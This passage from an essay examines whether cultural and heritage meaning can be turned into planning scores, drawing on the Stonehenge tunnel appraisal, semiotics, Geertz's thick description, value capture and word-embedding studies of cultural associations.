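Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that nobody can avoid trading heritage against other things. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee wanted a longer tunnel with both ends outside the site. Highways England estimated that this would add 4 kilometres and about £1.2 billion. It rejected the proposal as unaffordable, and also thought the extra length would bring no significant further benefit to the site. On this view, officials were already weighing heritage against money when they declined to spend £1.2 billion to avoid the cuttings, whatever they thought about pricing monuments. A stated price lets the public see that judgement and criticise it.

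This is a strong point against anyone who thinks that refusing to name a price protects a monument, but it is weaker against Raz. The decision shows that officials chose not to spend the money, but not that they ranked the two options on a common scale. Someone torn between two options still has to pick one, and we can't infer that the one they picked seemed better to them. Implied prices also vary from one decision to the next. A government that pays to save one church and lets another fall down may be inconsistent, or it may be responding to differences between the churches that no scale measures.

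A second reply is that an unpriced good tends to count as zero. The standard road appraisal valued Stonehenge at zero and produced a benefit-cost ratio of 0.31. The auditors attribute the low ratio to the tunnel, which costs much more than widening the existing road. A planner who maximised the standard score would therefore have favoured a wider road past the stones. A rough price from a survey looks like an improvement on that.

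But a price can mislead when it covers only part of a good, as the unpriced cuttings show. Planners can also protect an unpriced good with a constraint instead of counting it as zero. Highways England never relied on the survey to choose the length of the tunnel. It agreed a minimum acceptable length with the National Trust, English Heritage, Historic England and Wiltshire Council, and rejected a 2.5-kilometre tunnel because its western entrance would have been visible from the stones. This constraint protected the view regardless of the time savings. It was too lenient to satisfy the inspectors, but its lack of a price was not the problem.

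Constraints also have drawbacks, and somebody has to judge whether to accept them. The best-performing alternative, a surface road to the south of the site, would have been about £400 million cheaper, but it would have crossed 22 kilometres of countryside and sent more traffic through villages. Cost-benefit analysis is good at producing figures like the £400 million. Ministers could also have used it to learn that the tunnel would lose £783 million on everything except heritage, and then decided in public whether a quieter Stonehenge with a cutting through its western side was worth at least that much. They could have decided this without knowing whether £955 million was the right figure, or whether a right figure existed.

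## The argument that cultural meaning cannot be scored

The Stonehenge survey recorded what people said they would pay for quieter surroundings, but not what the stones mean to them. Drawing on semiotics (the study of signs) and anthropology, some scholars of culture doubt that any survey could turn that meaning into a number. Their argument applies to any score that a planning system might give to a shrine, a market or a street, so it goes beyond the complaint that prices are inaccurate.

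### How a building becomes a sign

A sign is anything that stands for something else to someone. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913) held that signs get their meaning from their contrasts with other signs. Nothing in the sound of "cottage" resembles a small house, and the word means what it does partly because English also has "hut", "house" and "mansion". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) emphasised the role of the interpreter and divided signs into icons, which resemble what they stand for; indices, which are physically connected to it; and symbols, which depend on convention. A hollow worn into a church step is an index of the people who have climbed it, but a surveyor assessing the building's condition would record it as damage.

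The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco (1932–2016) drew on both traditions. His *A Theory of Semiotics* treats a sign as a correlation, not a thing, which makes it easier to see how one object can carry several meanings. He also applied the idea to architecture. Kaminer's *Vulgar architecture vulgar politics* quotes his view that a tool communicates its function even when nobody is using it. People who see a staircase, for example, understand that they can climb it. *Semiotics and design* (Holt, 2017) explains that Eco distinguished this primary function of an object from its secondary functions, which are its further associations. The steps of a courthouse lead to the door, but their width and height may also suggest the authority of the law.

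Leaving associations out of the objective function doesn't remove them from the result. Krampen points out that designing a building as "mere construction" is itself a choice of style, so a program that optimizes only for cost will still produce buildings that people interpret. Distances can also mislead. Holt reports the French critic Roland Barthes's observation that two districts can touch on the map yet signify such different experiences that nothing links them in meaning. The Beijing formula would count a school 400 metres away as accessible even if families thought of that side of the road as somebody else's neighbourhood.

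A building's cultural meaning can change greatly while the building stays the same. The Texas School Book Depository in Dallas was an ordinary seven-storey brick warehouse until 22 November 1963, when Lee Harvey Oswald shot President John F. Kennedy from its sixth floor. By the next day, people around the world associated the building with the assassination, but any score based only on physical features, such as its height, brickwork and floor area, would have been the same as on the day before the shooting. Some residents wanted to demolish it, but Dallas County bought it in 1977, and the sixth floor later became a museum.

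A place can acquire architectural meaning even without a building. *The Semiotics of the Built Environment* gives the example of a meadow where elders sit in a circle once a month. A land-use map would presumably show it as open space.

### Winks, sheep and cockfights

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) makes the best-known case for describing culture in words. It borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which three boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, one is winking to a friend as part of a conspiracy, and one is parodying the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement each time. "Rapidly contracting his right eyelid" is a thin description of what each boy does. A thick description includes the intentions and shared conventions that make one movement a signal and another a joke.

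Geertz also retells a story he heard in Morocco. In 1912, raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a customary trade pact, Cohen was entitled to compensation. He and a local sheikh seized the flock of the raiders' tribe, and after long negotiations the tribe agreed to pay him 500 sheep. French soldiers then accused Cohen of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. Everyone could have agreed on the number of sheep, but Cohen and the tribe saw them as payment of a debt, while the French saw them as evidence that he was spying.

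*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) summarises Geertz's most famous example, the Balinese cockfight. Owners sometimes bet a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that is visibly outmatched. The betting is mainly about alliances and saving face, and the birds stand for the men who own them. Someone who saw only the bets would conclude that the men are bad at gambling, and a program that used only the bets to infer their values might infer a preference for losing money.

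Some interpretations are still better than others. Geertz rejects the idea that culture is something in people's minds that can be analysed by formal methods like those of mathematics. But he also complains that interpreters too often escape systematic assessment, and says that a good account must tell winks from twitches. On the evidence of the story, the French were wrong about Cohen. Geertz's work therefore supports the claim that a count of sheep or eyelid movements leaves out meaning, but not the claim that nobody can judge one account of meaning better than another.

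### Meaning is not a metric

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, apply Geertz's distinction to large organisations and computer systems. They use the political scientist James C. Scott's term "legible" for what a system can perceive and process. A music streaming service can record how many times a listener clicks before choosing a song, but not whether the listener is working or entertaining friends. Large systems have had to standardise what they record, and Kommers and colleagues argue that this strips out the context that gives an activity its meaning. They conclude that better metrics won't be enough, and that such systems need to work with thick descriptions. They set out five challenges for anyone who tries this:

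- Meaning exists only in context. A swastika means one thing in Western Europe and another in a Buddhist country, and listing variables such as nationality and language does not capture the difference.
- Meaning has no single source of truth. A thumbs-up signals approval in some places and contempt in others, so a system should keep several interpretations instead of merging them.
- Both lived experience and critical distance are needed. A gambler talks about hitting it big where an AI researcher talks about sparse rewards, and neither description should replace the other.
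- What something means is a different question from how much it means. Psychologists often ask people to rate how meaningful an experience was, but the rating doesn't reveal what the experience meant.
- People make meaning and keep remaking it. The same events can receive different ratings when people tell them as part of different stories, and a system that measures meaning can itself change it.

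Kommers and colleagues do not reject numbers altogether. They say that several variables together can capture some of the context, and that a description should be judged by how much context it keeps rather than by whether it uses words or numbers.

### Three assumptions about values

Schmer-Galunder questions whether a system should optimise human values at all. She identifies three assumptions in current AI: that developers can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that these numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable target for optimisation.

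She disputes the assumption that numbers can express values by describing three distortions. Categorical distortion treats different kinds of things as amounts of the same thing. A treasured friend cannot be replaced by someone who performs the same social function, nor one people's ancestral territory by another's. Relational distortion separates an act from the relationships that give it significance, as when an observer sees only the bets at a cockfight. Temporal distortion treats a value as fixed when it is still developing, or when timing is part of it. Someone who repays a gift at once turns it into a transaction, because the delay is part of what makes it a gift.

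She first answers the assumption that numbers capture what matters with Campbell's view that real measurement requires addition, which beauty and justice don't allow. Her main example, from Scott, is German forestry in the eighteenth century. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil later deteriorated, and storms and disease did more damage. The full harm became visible only after several generations. A planning score tested a year after a district opens could miss such harm.

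Schmer-Galunder makes three objections to optimisation itself. The first is Goodhart's law. The second is that many values have a right amount, which a system that always seeks more will overshoot. Courage, for example, involves taking some risk, but not as much as possible. The third is that optimising for one idea of a good life settles a question that people should keep open.

Categorical distortion is a good objection to a weighted sum but a weaker objection to using numbers in general, because ranking two plans doesn't imply that what one destroys could replace what the other destroys. A planner could still protect a burial ground with a constraint.

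The objection about right amounts depends on confusing maximising a score with maximising the quantity it measures. An objective function can be highest at a moderate amount of that quantity, and the Sydney program penalised both too many trees and too few. Schmer-Galunder could reply that the right amount depends on the place and the people, so a target taken from 13 parts of Sydney may be wrong for another part of the city. That seems true, but it only supports using a different target in each place.

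She accepts optimisation for route planning and resource allocation, but objects to extending it to relationships, identity and care. City planning decisions can affect both areas. For example, a program that moves a bus stop to shorten journeys may also empty the café where the passengers used to meet.

### When the score replaces the value

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a number can change what people care about. Value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of those values, usually simplified and often a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over".

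One of his examples is a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera with a friend because it would add too little to the step counts on their Fitbits. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a better-documented case, the ranking of American law schools by US News and World Report. Before the ranking, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to consider what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Schools with unusual missions fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most gave those missions up.

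Nguyen distinguishes school administrators, who may have pursued a higher ranking only because they had to, from applicants, many of whom seem to have adopted the ranking as their own idea of what was best. These motives are hard to tell apart in practice, since employers also look at rankings, which gives ambitious applicants a reason to do the same. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer example because no reward depends on it. Its committee published the index with a long report warning that a single ranking oversimplifies the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rise in the ranking.

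Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, under which a score drifts away from something people still care about, so they can notice the drift and complain. After value capture, they may no longer hold the value that would let them notice. Nguyen also describes a partial form in which people keep the old words but decide every case by the metric. A council might still say it cares about the character of its streets while its officers approve whatever scores above 70.

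Nguyen thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable, because ready-made values save effort and are easy to explain to others. But they fit people's circumstances badly. He cites the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in dense cities value privacy in public and avoid eye contact, while people in quieter places can be friendly to everyone. A score for "sociable streets" based on small towns could make a city worse for its residents. People can use a metric without value capture if they regularly check it against what they care about and are willing to drop it.

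### Which numbers the argument rules out

The case against scoring combines several claims, and they differ in how much they exclude.

Because meaning depends on context, it can't be scored from the object alone. But a function could take both the object and its circumstances as inputs, and so give the Dallas warehouse different values on 21 and 23 November 1963. Nobody can list all the relevant circumstances, however. Holt describes how Eco tried in 1972 to break down the meaning of a column into its components and found the process potentially endless, because each component needed its own definition. A predictor of people's judgements doesn't need a complete list, though, and the same reply applies to Sibley's objection to formulas for grace.

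If a thing can have several valid meanings, no single score can represent its meaning for everybody. Scoring it separately for each group solves part of the problem. Suppose two groups both rate a statue of a general 9 out of 10 for importance. One group remembers him for liberating their town and wants to keep the statue, while the other remembers him for burning theirs and wants it gone. The scores don't show this conflict, but asking each group to rate keeping, moving and removing the statue would. Those ratings record what people want done rather than what the statue means, but a planner needs only these preferences to compare the three options.

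The reasons behind the ratings still matter because they can suggest an option that nobody has rated. If the second group mainly objects that the town has no memorial to its dead, a planner might propose one. Thick description may therefore be more useful for generating plans than for ranking them.

Because meaning changes over time, no score for it can be permanent, but a city could date its scores and renew them every few years. It is harder for a planner to predict what a building will mean decades after its construction, and describing meaning in words is no better for this than scoring it. A thick description of the Dallas warehouse written in 1962 would not have anticipated what the building came to mean. Geertz says that cultural theory is not, strictly speaking, predictive, and compares it to a doctor's diagnosis of a patient who is already ill. Holt makes a related criticism of semiotics,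 that it is good at analysing existing objects but struggles with design, because the object being designed doesn't exist yet.

A score can be accurate even if measurement alters meaning. Suppose residents value a market at 5 out of 10, and publishing any score s changes their valuation to 3 + s/2. Publishing 5 would move their valuation to 5.5, making the score wrong, but publishing 6 would move it to 6, making the score correct. If the scale has a top and a bottom and the valuation changes without sudden jumps as the published score varies, such a score always exists. At the bottom of the scale the valuation can't be lower than the score, and at the top it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere.

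Residents did not value the market at 6 until the score was published, so the score is accurate only because publishing it changed their views. This objection does not rule out any particular score, but it weakens the usual defence of scoring the most, because a survey that agrees with the score no longer shows that the score was right to begin with. Keeping the score secret would stop it from influencing residents directly, but they would then be unable to challenge it.

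### Cultural associations as directions

Researchers have in fact recovered some cultural meanings numerically, with a method close to Saussure's idea. Programs such as word2vec give each word a list of about 300 numbers, called a vector, based on which other words appear near it in a large body of text. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, in *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), used these vectors to measure associations with gender, class and race. To find the direction for gender, they subtracted the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", did the same for similar pairs such as "he" and "she", and averaged the results. If d is this direction and w is the vector for a word such as "steak", the word's association is

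(w · d) / (|w| × |d|)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |w| is the length of the vector. The score runs from −1 for the most feminine to 1 for the most masculine. For example, if each word had two numbers instead of 300 and the direction were (1, 0), a word at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.6 and one at (−0.8, 0.6) would score −0.8.

The researchers also asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, on scales from 0 to 100. They compared the average ratings with the scores from four sets of word vectors.

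| Source of the text | Correlation for gender | Correlation for race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. The method works best where people see large differences. The Google News vectors matched the survey's order for every pair of first names that differed significantly in racial association, but for only 52% of pairs of clothing items, which people hardly distinguished by race.

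These results refute the claim that numbers can't represent cultural meaning at all, but they also support the case against using a single number. The direction for gender accounts for only 0.57% of the variation among word vectors, and even the best possible single direction accounts for only 3.65%. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans used many sets of numbers to deal with changes over time and differences between societies, training separate models on American books from each decade of the twentieth century and on American and British books from around 1900.

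Later work found similar patterns inside large language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared models' internal representations of 360 words with ratings from 1,750 Americans on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Altering a word's representation to push it towards one end of a scale also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, more strongly when the scales had similar directions. In the paper's illustration, pushing "piano" towards beautiful also makes the model more likely to call it soft.

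*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the strongest dimension in both people's ratings and the models' embeddings was good versus bad. Beauty is therefore hard to adjust on its own. A score labelled "beautiful" may partly measure general approval, and a planner that weights beauty, safety and pleasantness separately could count the same approval three times.

The larger limitation is that these studies measure average associations with general words. They can estimate how people think of "church", but not what the church at Stewkley means to someone whose parents married there. The word vectors also reproduce prejudice, such as associating "doctor" more with White people than with Black people. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans want to preserve this association because they are describing a culture, but a planner that used the same vectors to decide which clinic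 looked most professional would act on the prejudice.

Art presents a similar problem when its meaning isn't visible. *Inching Towards Automated Understanding of the Meaning of Art* (Doboli, Zahedi and Gholamrezaei, 2023) reports that image-recognition networks classify art well when visible features such as colour and form define it, but do badly when the artist's intention or the viewer's understanding matters more. The paper uses Piet Mondrian's paintings as its test case because they look simple, with straight lines and a few plain colours, but have complex meanings.

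Doboli and colleagues compare understanding these paintings with designing electronic circuits and break both down into eight elements, including goals, beliefs, rules and expectations. A transistor can do only a few things in a circuit, whereas the art historian Michael Baxandall found seven meanings of baptism that bear on a single Renaissance painting. Doboli and colleagues also outline a three-step method for telling Mondrian's paintings from other art, using only the elements that have data. Recognising a Mondrian is much easier than saying what it means, so their work is more a list of what a model of artistic meaning would need than evidence that such a model works.

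Even a successful model would learn conventions that can change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue that people interpret art in museums in a way that art historians and critics developed over time to serve social purposes, and that new forms of art have repeatedly changed it.

### Judging plans in words

A language model could avoid some of these problems by working with written accounts. Residents would describe what their streets, shops and monuments mean to them. The model would then compare each plan with these accounts and explain which plan respects them best. Kommers and colleagues propose a general method of this kind, because language models can produce and process thick descriptions at a scale that human scholars can't.

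Yet the most concrete suggestion from Kommers and colleagues turns the descriptions back into numbers. It builds on qualitative coding, a common method in social science in which a researcher defines a theme in detail and then scores each text from 0 (absent) to 3 (very prominent). They want a language model to write new definitions for each situation and apply them, with human coders checking a sample.

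Writing new definitions for each situation keeps more of the context than using one formula for every city, but it makes plans harder to compare. Suppose one plan moves a market and another closes a prayer room. The model writes one definition of loss for the traders and another for the worshippers, and scores each loss as 2. Because the definitions differ, the matching scores don't show that the losses are equal. Choosing between the plans requires either a common definition or an overall judgement, and both bring back some of the standardisation that thick description was meant to avoid.

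Dropping the codes and asking the model only which plan is better still leaves a score, because consistent answers rank a finite list of plans, and each plan's rank can serve as its score. The model also calculates a probability for each possible reply. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked models whether they associated a word more with, for instance, "beautiful" or "ugly", and recorded the probability of each reply. A planner could do the same with "Plan A" and "Plan B".

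A model that processes residents' accounts is a real improvement, whatever arithmetic it uses, if the objection to scores was that one formula ignored local circumstances. But if the objection was that somebody has to decide how much one group's loss counts against another's, the score is still there but hidden, because that decision is now built into the model's output with no published weight. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could merely make standardisation "harder to discern".

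The model's explanation helps only if people can test it. Geertz warned against judging an interpretation by how well it holds together, because "there is nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". Language models write coherent prose about almost anything. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes judging them instead on whether they support an interpretation with evidence, consider plausible alternatives and respond to criticism. The project will begin with Danish literature, and the researchers say they still have to test how reliable the approach is.

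*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) adds that users, not models, ultimately attribute cultural meaning to what a model produces. On this view, residents should make the final judgment on whether the model has interpreted their accounts correctly. They could check and correct its interpretation of the market and the prayer room before it compares plans.

Residents could also make the final comparison themselves, without scoring anything, if there are only a few plans. Five plans make ten pairs, which a public meeting could discuss in an evening or two. The 5,000 designs from the Sydney program make about 12.5 million pairs, so a program would first have to use some kind of score to reduce them to five.
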